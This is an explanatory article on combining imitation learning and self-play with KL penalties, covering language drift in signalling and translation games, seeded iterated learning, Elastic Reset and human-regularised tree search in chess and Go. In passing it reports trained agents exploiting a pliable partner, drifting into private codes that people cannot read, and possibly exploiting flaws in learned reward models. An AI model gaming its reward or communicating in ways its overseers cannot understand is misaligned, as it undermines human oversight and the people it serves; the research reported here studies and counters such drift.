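# Interpolating between imitation learning and self-play in language model training

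## Imitation, self-play and the penalty that joins them

An AI system can learn to act by imitation, copying recorded human behaviour, or by self-play, practising with copies of itself and keeping what scores well. Imitation keeps the system close to how people behave, but its skill is limited by that of the people it copied. Self-play avoids this limit because it isn't tied to human behaviour, but that also means nothing keeps the resulting behaviour intelligible to people. Some methods combine the two by training for reward while penalising the system for moving away from a model of human behaviour. The same mathematics applies to board games, simulated driving and large language models.

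### Terms

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a driver who brakes at 80% of amber lights and drives through the rest has the policy (0.8, 0.2) in that situation. A language model is also a policy, and *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt as the situation and the possible answers as the actions.

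*Imitation learning*, also called behavioural cloning, trains a policy to give high probability to what people did. With language models, it is usually called supervised fine-tuning. *Self-play* trains a policy on interactions with current or past copies of itself, much as a person might practise chess by playing both sides of the board.

A *best response* is the policy that scores highest against a fixed set of other players. If a friend always throws rock, the best response is paper. An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. For example, when a phone call drops, it is an equilibrium for the person who placed the call to ring back while the other waits. If either switched alone, they would fail to reconnect because both would be ringing or both would be waiting.

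A *convention* is one of several workable ways to coordinate. For example, when a phone call is cut off, people can follow the rule that the caller rings back, but the opposite rule would work just as well. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) describes his 1969 notion as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention more operationally, as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour such that knowing it is enough for them to coordinate. Under that definition, some conventions can bring much higher rewards than others, so the one people use may not be the best available.

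### Why self-play is sound in chess and unsound on the road

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Self-play needs no human data in these games. Suppose it reaches an equilibrium in which the first player scores v on average. The second player cannot gain by changing policy alone, and since the first player loses only what the second gains, no such change can push the first player's average below v. The first player's policy therefore guarantees an average of at least v against any opponent, including a human who plays nothing like the training partner. Every equilibrium gives the same guarantee, so it does not matter which one training finds.

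The guarantee depends on convergence. In rock-paper-scissors, copies that keep best-responding to each other cycle endlessly from rock to paper to scissors. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) therefore limits the claim to "principled" self-play algorithms. The guarantee also covers only not losing on average. The equilibrium policy, which plays each move a third of the time, breaks even against an opponent who always throws rock, even though paper would win every time.

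Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each scores 1 if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and 0 otherwise. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Self-play from a random start settles on one of these and then scores 1 with its own copy. If it settled on the left and the local drivers keep right, it scores 0 with them. More training cannot help, because the training score is already at its maximum. Real tasks contain many such choices. Ten independent two-way choices give 1,024 possible conventions, so if self-play picks blindly, it has about a one in a thousand chance of matching people on all ten.

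*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) distinguishes zero-sum games from shared-payoff games by what happens when the other player errs. A human's mistake helps the agent in a zero-sum game but hurts both players when they share the payoff, especially if the agent did not expect it. To an agent trained through self-play, even a perfectly competent human seems to err constantly, because the human does not play as the agent does.

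Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, observed the failure in a traffic game, where ten agents with a limited field of view steer across a grid to their goals. Separate training runs produced two incompatible conventions about which side of the road to use. Agents scored well with their training partners and worse with agents that had learned the other convention. Language is the extreme case because, as Bakhtin and colleagues point out, agents that learn to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English. They make this argument about Diplomacy, a seven-player board game that requires both cooperation and competition, and add that unlimited computing power would not fix the problem.

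Researchers can partly measure how much human cooperation rests on conventions. *The Convention Gap* (2026) compared the outcomes of card plays in a cooperative game with what the literal content of the available information would predict. The gap was 26.2 percentage points between human partners, 16.4 for humans playing with AI partners, and −0.6 between AIs. In human pairs, the card played failed less often than the card that looked safest on the literal information alone. Conventions fit this pattern but, according to the paper, are not the only possible explanation. One could learn very little about the gap between human partners from a score in AI-only play.

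When players must coordinate, a training method needs some source of information about people. Pure imitation provides it but produces weaker play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that policies cloned from experts play much worse than those experts in games that need deep planning.

### Measuring the distance from human play

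Combining the two requires a measure of how far a policy has moved from human behaviour. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*. For a policy π and a *reference policy* ρ, a fixed policy usually learned from human data, it is

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / ρ(a) ),

where the sum runs over all actions a and the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise. Many papers call ρ the anchor.

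The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters. The *reverse* KL, KL(π ‖ ρ), averages over the actions of the trained policy π. It becomes very large when π takes actions that the reference policy ρ almost never takes, but increases little when π drops something that ρ does. The *forward* KL, KL(ρ ‖ π), averages over the actions of ρ, so it becomes very large when π gives almost no probability to something people do.

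If human drivers at a junction wave the other car through half the time and go first half the time, a policy that always waves has a reverse KL of log 2, about 0.69, and an infinite forward KL. If humans always wave and the policy goes first one time in ten, the reverse KL is infinite and the forward KL is only about 0.11. A reverse KL penalty therefore discourages a policy from doing what people do not do, while a forward KL penalty discourages it from leaving out anything they do.

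Imitation learning uses the forward order, minimising the KL from the data's distribution to the policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that this is the same as maximising the probability of human data, up to a constant. Reward training with a penalty mostly uses the reverse order. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual stages of language model training in these terms.

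### The penalised objective and its solution

Let r(a) be the reward for action a, with the other players held fixed. The penalised objective is expected reward minus a multiple of the reverse KL:

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − λ KL(π ‖ ρ).

λ is the *regularisation strength*, often written β in work on language models. The best-known use of this objective is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where r comes from a model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), the penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation of the reward, loss of earlier abilities, and *language drift*, in which a model's language gradually departs from human usage as it trains for reward.

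The objective has an exact solution. Define a new policy q by

q(a) = ρ(a) exp( r(a)/λ ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ρ(a) exp(r(a)/λ) over all actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = λ log( q(a)/ρ(a) ) + λ log Z. Put this in place of r(a) in the objective, and the terms in ρ cancel:

J(π) = λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ q).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals q, so q is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula with calculus. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating, with ρ as the prior and exp(r/λ) as the evidence.

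In an example with three possible actions, the reference probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the rewards are (0, 1, 2), so people most often choose the action with the lowest reward. At λ = 1, the unnormalised weights are 0.7, 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum, about 1.98, gives the policy.

| λ | Policy | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
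| very large | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.62, 0.23, 0.15) | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 1 | (0.35, 0.27, 0.37) | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | (0.002, 0.035, 0.962) | 1.96 | 2.11 |
| near zero | (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 2.30 |

The policy goes from plain imitation in the top row to a plain best response in the bottom row, which is also the target of reward training without a penalty. Korbak and colleagues stress that such training would collapse the policy onto the single best answer even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration.

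Much of the formula's behaviour follows from the ratio of two actions' probabilities, in which Z cancels:

q(a)/q(b) = ( ρ(a)/ρ(b) ) × exp( (r(a) − r(b))/λ ).

If two actions earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference, whatever λ is. An action that the reference never takes keeps probability zero. An action that humans favour and a less common one with a higher reward are equally likely at one value of λ. For the first and third actions above, that value is 2/log 7, or about 1.03, so the third is only slightly more likely at λ = 1.

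GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, calculate the ratio's effect at settings people use for language models. With a penalty strength of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equal answers more than 10^43 times as likely as the other, so the penalty does almost nothing to keep the model producing both.

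They also dispute the popular rule of thumb that a reverse penalty yields narrow policies and a forward one broad policies. With the forward penalty, the solution is λρ(a)/(Λ − r(a)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example at λ = 0.25, this gives about (0.09, 0.05, 0.87), which leaves the human favourite far more probability than the reverse penalty does. At λ = 1, however, it gives about (0.32, 0.17, 0.51), which is more concentrated on the highest-reward action than the reverse solution. The strength of the penalty matters at least as much as whether it is forward or reverse. Jacob and colleagues likewise found that the exact form of the penalty was not critical for their games.

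In self-play the rewards depend on what the other copies do, so all the players' policies must satisfy the formula against one another at the same time. In the narrow-road example, this can select a convention. Suppose the reference keeps right 90% of the time. At λ = 1 the only self-consistent outcome is that both copies keep right about 96% of the time, more reliably than the humans they started from. As λ falls to about 0.18, this remains the only kind of outcome, and the copies keep right even more often. Below that, the penalty is too weak to rule out the wrong convention, in which both copies almost always keep left, and which convention they settle on depends on where training starts.

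### Two references at once

Self-play runs in rounds, and the policy as it stands after a given round is an *iterate*. A designer may want to hold each new iterate close to the last one, for stability, and also close to the human reference. That means two penalties, with weights α and 1 − α. Writing the previous iterate as p and expanding both divergences gives

α KL(π ‖ p) + (1 − α) KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(a) log π(a) − Σ π(a) log( p(a)^α ρ(a)^(1−α) ).

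The product inside the last logarithm does not sum to one, so we divide it by its sum, C. The result is a policy m, the *geometric mixture* of p and ρ, and the right-hand side becomes KL(π ‖ m) − log C. Since C does not depend on π, the two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty towards m. For example, with equal weights, the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) have the products √0.45 ≈ 0.671 and √0.05 ≈ 0.224. Dividing these by their sum gives (0.75, 0.25), whereas a plain average gives (0.7, 0.3).

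*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves the identity for any number of references and shows that forward KL penalties lead to the plain average instead. The two differ most when a reference gives an answer zero probability. The geometric mixture then gives that answer zero probability too, whereas the average still gives it some probability if any other reference does.

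Alami and colleagues use the identity to give a self-play method for language models a pull towards the base model. This pull matters because small changes accumulate over rounds. Suppose the rewards stay fixed and each round penalises the policy only for moving away from the previous iterate. Every round then multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/λ), so n rounds at strength λ end where a single round at λ/n would. Sixteen rounds at λ = 4 turn (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into (0.002, 0.035, 0.962). If half the penalty's weight goes to the human reference instead, the rounds converge to the solution for λ = 2, about (0.54, 0.25, 0.21). Rewards in actual self-play shift as the opponents change, so the arithmetic is only a guide, but small steps alone clearly do not keep a policy near its starting point.

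### Where the pull can act

The penalty is one way to bring human data to bear on self-play. The pull can act in four places.

Training minimises a quantity called the loss, to which a KL penalty is usually added. Lerer and Peysakhovich instead added the negative log-probability of a small sample of human-style behaviour, which pulls the policy toward that behaviour in the forward KL direction. In their traffic game, a few observations per agent were enough for self-play to find the right convention, though too few for imitation alone to produce a good driver.

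Some ways of implementing the penalty can remove its pull. Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so language model training estimates the KL from samples. Shah and colleagues show that the simplest estimate works as intended when it is subtracted from the reward. When the same estimate is added directly to the loss, its gradient averages zero, so it exerts no pull on average. In their experiments, this version also made training unstable at several penalty strengths.

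Training can keep using human examples while the model learns from its own output. In the method that Alami and colleagues study, the preferred answer in every training pair comes from a human-annotated dataset and the rejected one comes from earlier versions of the model. The human examples therefore pull the model toward human answers only on the range of prompts the dataset covers.

The simplest pull on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is to start self-play from weights trained on human data. This pull acts only at the start. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, in a class of games where conformity by one player encourages conformity by the other, setting the starting policy from observed behaviour can widen but never narrow the range of starting policies that lead to the observed convention.

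Another option is to replace the fixed reference with a running average of the model's own weights during training, as Zhang and Ba (2026) do in *EMA Policy Gradient*. With this change and a new way of estimating the KL, a small model scored 53.9% on a set of olympiad problems, compared with 50.8% for the training method they built on. But because the average moves with the policy, it steadies training without permanently tying the model to human data.

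A policy can train with a model of people instead of a copy of itself. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* cloned a human model from games between people, then trained an agent to work with the clone. The resulting agents did better than both self-play agents and the clone used directly as the agent. The human data constrains only the partner, so the agent can still depart from human habits wherever the clone cooperates, including where the clone imitates people poorly.

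## Signalling and translation games: alternating self-play with human data

Researchers studied language drift in small games in which two agents had to communicate to score, years before it resurfaced in reasoning models trained for reward. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, built agents that bargain in English. Two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and must agree on who gets what. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole set, and both score zero if they fail to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 such dialogues between people and trained a model to imitate them. They then trained it to score points by bargaining with a copy of itself.

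They kept the copy fixed because updating both agents made the messages diverge from human language. They also made one update on the human dialogues after every four reward updates. The agent still fit human messages slightly less well after training. Its perplexity on them, roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing between, rose from 5.47 to 5.86.

The reward-trained agent beat the imitation model by 7.1 points to 4.2. With people it averaged 4.3, less than the imitation model's 4.7, because fewer dialogues ended in a deal (67.3%, down from 76.5%). Agents that pursued points tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked better on the fixed copy of the imitation model than on people, who often preferred to walk away with nothing. Training against a fixed partner mostly preserved the agent's English, but the partner gave in more easily than people did, and the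 agent learned to exploit that. An agent that kept the imitation model's weights and simulated the rest of the conversation before each message did better with people, averaging 5.2 points.

### Three kinds of drift

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of language drift, with examples from earlier systems. In structural drift, the grammar deteriorates, as when "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". In semantic drift, words change their meaning, as when one translation system came to write "an old teaching" for "an old man". In functional drift, the language leads to unexpected actions, as when an agent agrees to one deal and then carries out another.

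*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) had proposed a similar scheme, but its third kind was *pragmatic* drift, in which the trained partner reads a message differently from how a person would. In the paper's game, the speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and the listener must pick it out. In one round the speaker wrote "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess, but the trained listener chose correctly because the pair had settled on a private meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow.

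To see whether this could happen without any other drift, the researchers let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene. As they trained more parts of the two agents together, the trained listener's accuracy rose from 88% to 96%, while human listeners' accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. Every message was fluent and true, so checking grammar or truth would not have revealed the problem.

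Lazaridou and colleagues also compared several ways of combining human captions with reward, and tested each with human listeners on pairs of similar scenes. A speaker trained from scratch reached 98% accuracy with its own listener but 50%, or chance, with people. A captioning model that never saw the other scene in the pair reached 78% with people. Training that model for reward lowered its accuracy with people to 62%, and adding a KL penalty raised it only to 69%, still below the 78% it reached without reward training.

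The best method kept the captioning model fixed and trained a small second model to choose among 20 of its captions. This reached 86% with people. Reward could change which caption the speaker used but not the English in it. The method depends on at least one of the 20 captions fitting the situation, so the researchers expected it to do poorly with general language models, whose samples might not include one that fits.

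### In what order to use human data and self-play

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, introduced the term *supervised self-play* for any method that combines imitation of human data with self-play, and compared ways of scheduling the two.

The experiments used two games. The object reconstruction game is a version of the signalling game that David Lewis used to study conventions. The speaker sees an object with six properties, each with ten possible values, and sends six words. The listener must recover all six properties. A program supplies the target language, which has one word for each value. In the image game, the speaker describes a photograph and the listener must pick it out from a set of ten, with English captions as the target language. The researchers tested how well listeners understood an expert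 speaker of the target language, a test that a pair with a private code would fail.

The schedules were:

- self-play until the pair succeeds, then human data;
- human data first, then self-play only;
- a random choice between the two at every step;
- human data first, then alternating blocks of self-play and human data;
- the same alternation with the speaker's weights frozen, either throughout or at random times.

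In both games, training on all the human data before any self-play worked better than starting with self-play. It needed the fewest examples to reach 95% accuracy in the object game, and it gave the highest accuracy with 10,000 examples in the image game. This went against a common approach at the time, which was to let agents invent a language and hope to translate it into a human one later.

Lowe and colleagues offer three reasons. One is that inventing a language is hard. If the speaker's messages carry no information, the listener may as well ignore them, and if the listener ignores them, the speaker gains nothing by changing them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and agents that start from nothing can get stuck in it. Another reason is that the languages agents invent usually differ too much from human language to help them learn it.

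The remaining reason is that human data added after self-play repairs an invented language only for the words it covers. Suppose there are three colours, and the human data covers the words "red" and "blue" but not "green". After self-play, a listener takes "red" to mean blue, "blue" to mean green and "green" to mean red. The human data corrects the first two words but not the third, so "red" and "green" both mean red, and no word means green. If the human data comes first, it fixes the meanings of "red" and "blue", and self-play can then reach a perfect score only if "green" means green.

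When more words are missing from the data, self-play can give each one a distinct meaning, but it can't ensure that the meaning is correct. Still, the order of self-play and training on human data matters even under ideal conditions. The researchers wrote 50 artificial languages with exactly the same structure as the target language and trained a listener on agents that spoke them. That listener needed three times as many examples of the target language as one trained on agents that had started with human data.

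In the image game, however, training on human data first and then only by self-play did much worse than the schedules that kept returning to human data. Those schedules performed similarly, though freezing the speaker helped slightly. The researchers doubt that the same ranking would hold elsewhere.

In the alternating runs, accuracy with the target language usually fell after each block of self-play and recovered after the next block of human data, ending higher overall. Plotted against success in self-play, accuracy formed a zig-zag. Many possible languages fit a limited set of human examples, and self-play rules out those that do not work in the game. Self-play also causes some drift from the target language, which the next block of human data corrects. Without those later blocks, human data influences only the starting weights, and self-play can gradually undo that influence.

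The data still did not fully determine how the listeners behaved. When the researchers trained 50 pairs from different random starts, the listeners often disagreed about the same image. A single listener trained to imitate all 50 did better than one trained alone, and a vote among the 50 did better still.

### A game that measures drift

In these games the researchers had to infer drift from how well listeners coped with an expert. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a game in which they could measure drift directly. One model, the speaker, translates French into English. A second, the listener, translates that English into German, and the reward depends only on the German. Both models first learn from human translations of talks. The game uses photograph captions in French and German. Each caption also has an English version, which the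 models never see during the game but which researchers can use to score the speaker's translations. They use BLEU, which measures how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a human-written version, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Training for reward raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 but lowered the English score from 27.2 to 12.4. Adding a bonus for messages to which an English language model assigned high probability brought the English score back to 21.6. This bonus addresses structural drift but not semantic drift. In the paper's example, "democracy is a political system" would pass as a message about two elephants and a lion. Adding a second bonus for messages that matched the photograph raised the English score to 23.7.

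With both bonuses, the German score also rose, to 27.9. Keeping the messages close to English therefore helped training find a better way to do the task than the private code.

### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues wanted to prevent drift without returning to the human data and without adding a bonus or penalty. Their method, *seeded iterated learning*, works as follows:

1. Start with a speaker and a listener trained on human data. These are the students.
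2. Copy both. The copies are the teachers.
3. Train the teachers together for reward for a limited time.
4. Generate messages from the teacher speaker, always taking its most probable next word.
5. Train the student speaker to imitate those messages, briefly.
6. Train the student listener for reward, with the student speaker held fixed.
7. Return to step 2 with the updated students.

In the translation game, each round had 4,000 steps of reward training for the teachers, 200 steps of imitation for the student speaker and 300 steps for the student listener.

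The idea comes from the linguist Simon Kirby's work on how languages evolve. Each generation learns from a limited sample of what the previous one said. Regular patterns survive because learners can work them out from a few examples, while arbitrary ones tend to die out. Brief imitation should act as a similar bottleneck, passing on the systematic part of what the teacher has learned but losing much of its odd wording.

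Some evidence supports this account. After most rounds of imitation, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. When the researchers stopped the cycle partway and continued with ordinary reward training, the English deteriorated sharply while the German kept improving. If the account is right, very long imitation should also do harm, because the student would then copy the teacher's oddities too. This happened when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which carry more information, but not when it learned from the teacher's messages.

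Each round starts from the latest student, so human data influences training only through the first student. When the researchers instead restarted every student from the original model, the task score soon stopped improving.

The first test of the method used a smaller version of the object game, with five properties of five values each, or 3,125 objects. The agents learned the target language from only 10 objects, played on 30 more and were tested on the rest. At the start, the listener recovered about 65% of properties and the speaker used about 65% of words correctly. Plain reward training and supervised self-play raised both scores, but the task score rose more than the language score, so listeners were recovering some properties from the wrong words. Seeded iterated learning reached clearly higher final scores on both measures. The setting is artificially hard because, with more than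 10 labelled objects, the agents solved the game completely and there was no drift to study.

The translation game gives a more realistic comparison. Supervised self-play uses a weight to balance imitation of human data against reward, much as λ balances a KL penalty against reward.

| Training | German (task) | English (language) |
|---|---|---|
| Human data only | 15.7 | 29.4 |
| Reward, speaker frozen | 22.0 | 29.4 |
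| Reward only | 27.1 | 14.5 |
| Supervised self-play, weight 0.1 | 27.4 | 19.2 |
| Supervised self-play, weight 1 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| Supervised self-play, weight 5 | 24.6 | 30.8 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 |

Seeded iterated learning kept the English score where it began and had the best German score, but only by about one point over supervised self-play at weight 1. Twenty-two people also compared pairs of English captions. When they could see the French, they preferred seeded iterated learning to the original model 60% of the time and to supervised self-play 63% of the time, but neither difference was statistically significant.

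In the same game, a reverse KL penalty scored below plain reward training in both languages. Lu and colleagues blame the part of the divergence that rewards random output, Σ π(a) log π(a). When they dropped it and kept only the part that favours probable English, the model beat plain reward training but still drifted more than with seeded iterated learning. The choice of reference model probably hurt too, because it modelled English captions and had no access to the French, so staying close to it did nothing to preserve the meaning.

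### Combining the two methods

The scores in the table come from the point in each run where the German was best, so they may not reflect what happens later. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), ran the comparison for longer and found a weakness in each method.

With supervised self-play, the English score collapsed suddenly and reproducibly after about 150,000 steps. Giving the human data more weight only delayed the collapse and lowered the German score. The researchers compared the gradients from the reward and the human data, which are the directions in which each pushes the model's weights. The gradients were unrelated for most of training but began to oppose each other when the score collapsed. One possible cause is that the human data consisted of talks while the game used captions, so the two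 trained the model towards different kinds of English. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers say the exact mechanism is unclear.

Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but the resulting model gave people's English captions a lower probability than supervised self-play did. Its own sentences still scored well as English under a separate language model. These two measurements correspond to the two directions of the KL divergence between the model and human language. The model's output was close to human language, but the model covered the text people write less well, so it had probably lost some of the variety in human English.

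The combined method adds the human-data loss to the teachers' reward training in step 3. The student still learns only from the teacher's messages, so the conflicting gradients never act on it directly. The combined method avoided the collapse, had the highest English score of the methods compared and kept a similar German score. It assigned human captions a higher probability than seeded iterated learning did, but a lower one than supervised self-play. The researchers also tried mixing human examples into the student's training data instead, but the results depended heavily on the proportions and were never as good.

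### Elastic Reset

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, rebuilt the translation game with newer models and could not reproduce the results for seeded iterated learning. In their version, the method scored 28.2 for German and 27.3 for English, both lower than plain reward training. Two of the method's inventors, Florian Strub and Aaron Courville, co-authored the later paper, and the team worked with the original authors for many months. The group suspects that differences in the pretrained models explain the discrepancy.

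Their own method, Elastic Reset, keeps the idea of periodically going back to an earlier model but drops the teacher and student. Let θ be the weights of the model in training and θ₀ its initial weights. Alongside θ, the method keeps a moving average m, which starts at θ₀ and changes after every step:

m ← (1 − η) θ + η m,

where η is a number just below one. At long intervals, the method replaces θ with m and then sets m back to θ₀. In the experiments with a separate value function, a learned estimate of how much reward is still to come, the reset leaves it alone. The model can therefore regain its reward quickly, with better guidance than it had the first time.

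The team ran the translation game for 50,000 steps with two resets.

| Training | German (task) | English (language) |
|---|---|---|
| Human data only | 23.8 | 36.2 |
| Reward, speaker frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Reward only | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| Reward and human data | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Reward and KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset scored 0.3 points lower than the KL penalty on German but 5.5 points higher on English. The comparison somewhat favours Elastic Reset, because the penalty's reference was again a general model of English rather than the original translator.

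The other two experiments used the initial model as the reference. In one, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completed film reviews and earned reward for positive sentiment. Elastic Reset's final score was 0.611, compared with 0.596 for standard training with a KL penalty, and their perplexities on real reviews were 33.3 and 33.5 respectively. Both differences are within the margin of error. Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that final scores are a poor basis for comparison because researchers choose when to stop training. They instead plot drift against reward over the whole run, which shows that Elastic Reset drifted less at every level of reward.

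In the largest experiment, LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, learned to answer technical questions using rewards from a model trained on users' votes. Elastic Reset gained slightly more reward than standard training (0.96 against 0.81). The clearest difference was in how much programming ability the model lost. It solved 11.0% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt before training, 7.8% after standard training, and 11.0% after Elastic Reset. Both runs used the same KL penalty, so the experiment tested resets as an addition to the penalty rather than a replacement for it.

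The film-review experiments give some evidence on whether Elastic Reset can replace the penalty. Without a penalty, Elastic Reset matched the best result of standard training with one, and adding a weak penalty improved it further. Standard training was much more sensitive to the penalty's strength, because a stronger penalty gave a better balance of reward and drift but slowed learning.

It is less clear why the resets work. In the translation game, η was 0.99 and the resets were 23,000 steps apart. If the average is updated at every step, the initial model's share of it falls below 1% after about 460 steps, so by these figures a reset returns the model to an average of its own recent weights rather than to somewhere near the initial model. But the English score recovered sharply at the first reset. Either much of the drift was noise that averaging removes, or the average changed more slowly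 in practice than the description implies. Leaving out the return of m to θ₀ made almost no difference in the translation game, which fits the first explanation. In the film-review task, however, the two-part reset did better than resetting only to the average or straight to the initial model.

The method also has practical limits. The researchers chose the time between resets by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting. They also measured success with learned reward models rather than human judges, so some of the gain could come from exploiting flaws in those models.

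### Averaging without resets

Averaging a model's weights with those it started from is closely related to the KL penalty. If a model's log-probabilities were linear in its weights, apart from normalisation, averaging two sets of weights would average the log-probabilities, giving the geometric mixture of the two policies. Real networks are not linear, so averaging weights only approximates this mixture.

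*Flexible Realignment* avoids the approximation by averaging the outputs. In this method, which *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes, the reference model and the reward-trained model each score every possible next word, and a weighted average of the scores decides the choice. Suppose training has reached the ideal solution at regularisation strength λ, so that q(a) is proportional to ρ(a) exp(r(a)/λ). Give the trained model a weight w and the reference a weight 1 − w. The mixture is then

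ρ(a)^(1−w) q(a)^w ∝ ρ(a) exp( w r(a)/λ ),

which is the ideal solution at strength λ/w. In the earlier example with three actions, mixing the reference (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) equally with the policy for λ = 1 gives (0.54, 0.25, 0.21), the policy for λ = 2. A developer can therefore train once and choose afterwards how far to move from the reference. The identity is exact for complete answers. Applied one word at a time, it is an approximation, because the scores for each word are normalised without regard to what may follow.

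Zhang and Ba use their moving average as a KL reference and never replace the model with it, whereas Elastic Reset does replace the model with its average. Their average is closer to the slowly changing copy of the network that has long provided a steady target in deep Q-learning, a method for training agents to estimate the value of their actions.

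## Chess, Go and Diplomacy: search held close to human play

The bargaining agent that did best with people simulated the rest of the conversation before sending each message. This kind of lookahead, called *search*, improves a policy at decision time without further training. But search that optimizes only for winning can depart completely from the human policy. Jacob and colleagues used chess, Go, Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi to test search with a KL penalty that limits this departure.

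### Tree search with a human prior

AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. The search uses a policy ρ that suggests moves and a value function that estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. AlphaZero learns the policy and value function through self-play, but Jacob and colleagues used networks that had learned them from human games.

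The search follows one line of play at a time. In each position along the line, it picks the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c ρ(a) √N / (1 + n(a)),

where n(a) is the number of times it has tried move a there, N is the total for all moves, Q(a) is the average result of those tries and c is a constant that the designer sets. When the line reaches a new position, the value function scores it, and the score enters the average Q of every move on the line. After a fixed number of these lines, called playouts, the program plays each move with a probability proportional to its number of visits.

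AlphaZero's designers arrived at this rule by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately maximises value minus a KL penalty. Let k be the number of legal moves, and write the share of visits as π(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (k + N), which counts one extra visit per move to avoid dividing by zero. The quantity above then becomes

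Q(a) + λ ρ(a)/π(a), with λ = c √N / (k + N).

Now take the penalised objective

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(ρ ‖ π).

Its derivative with respect to π(a) is also Q(a) + λ ρ(a)/π(a). Each playout therefore visits the move for which a larger share of visits would raise the penalised objective fastest, and the shares move towards the policy that maximises it. The equation in Jacob and colleagues' paper has a plus sign before the divergence, which would reward departures from human play, but the derivation requires a minus sign.

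The penalty here is the forward KL, so the solution again has the form λρ(a)/(Λ − Q(a)). The penalty's strength is proportional to c and, for a given c, falls roughly as 1/√N. A longer search therefore gives more weight to its own value estimates and less to the human policy, unless the designer raises c to compensate.

Jacob and colleagues used 50 playouts per move, which leave 49 visits to divide among the moves. When they convert c into λ, they set k to zero, because a Go position can have up to 362 legal moves and the extra visits would far outnumber the real ones. This makes λ equal to c/7. Suppose people play one move 60% of the time and another 40%, and the search values the less popular move 0.2 higher, which means its chance of winning is ten percentage points higher. The popular move then gets 57% of the probability at c = 10, 43% at c = 2 and 18% at c = 0.5.

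### Predicting chess and Go players

The chess networks came from Maia, a family of models that each imitate players in a narrow rating band on the online chess server Lichess. For Go, the researchers trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from the next two years.

Accuracy is the percentage of positions in which the model's top choice was the move the person played. The win rates are against the same network without search, and the chess win rates are for the 1900 model.

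| c | λ | Chess, 1100 | Chess, 1500 | Chess, 1900 | Go | Chess wins | Go wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no search | – | 51.1 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 57.8 | – | – |
| 10 | 1.43 | 51.2 | 52.7 | 53.6 | 58.1 | 72% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 51.3 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 58.3 | 80% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 54.3 | 58.5 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 49.5 | 51.9 | 53.8 | 58.1 | 92% | 95% |
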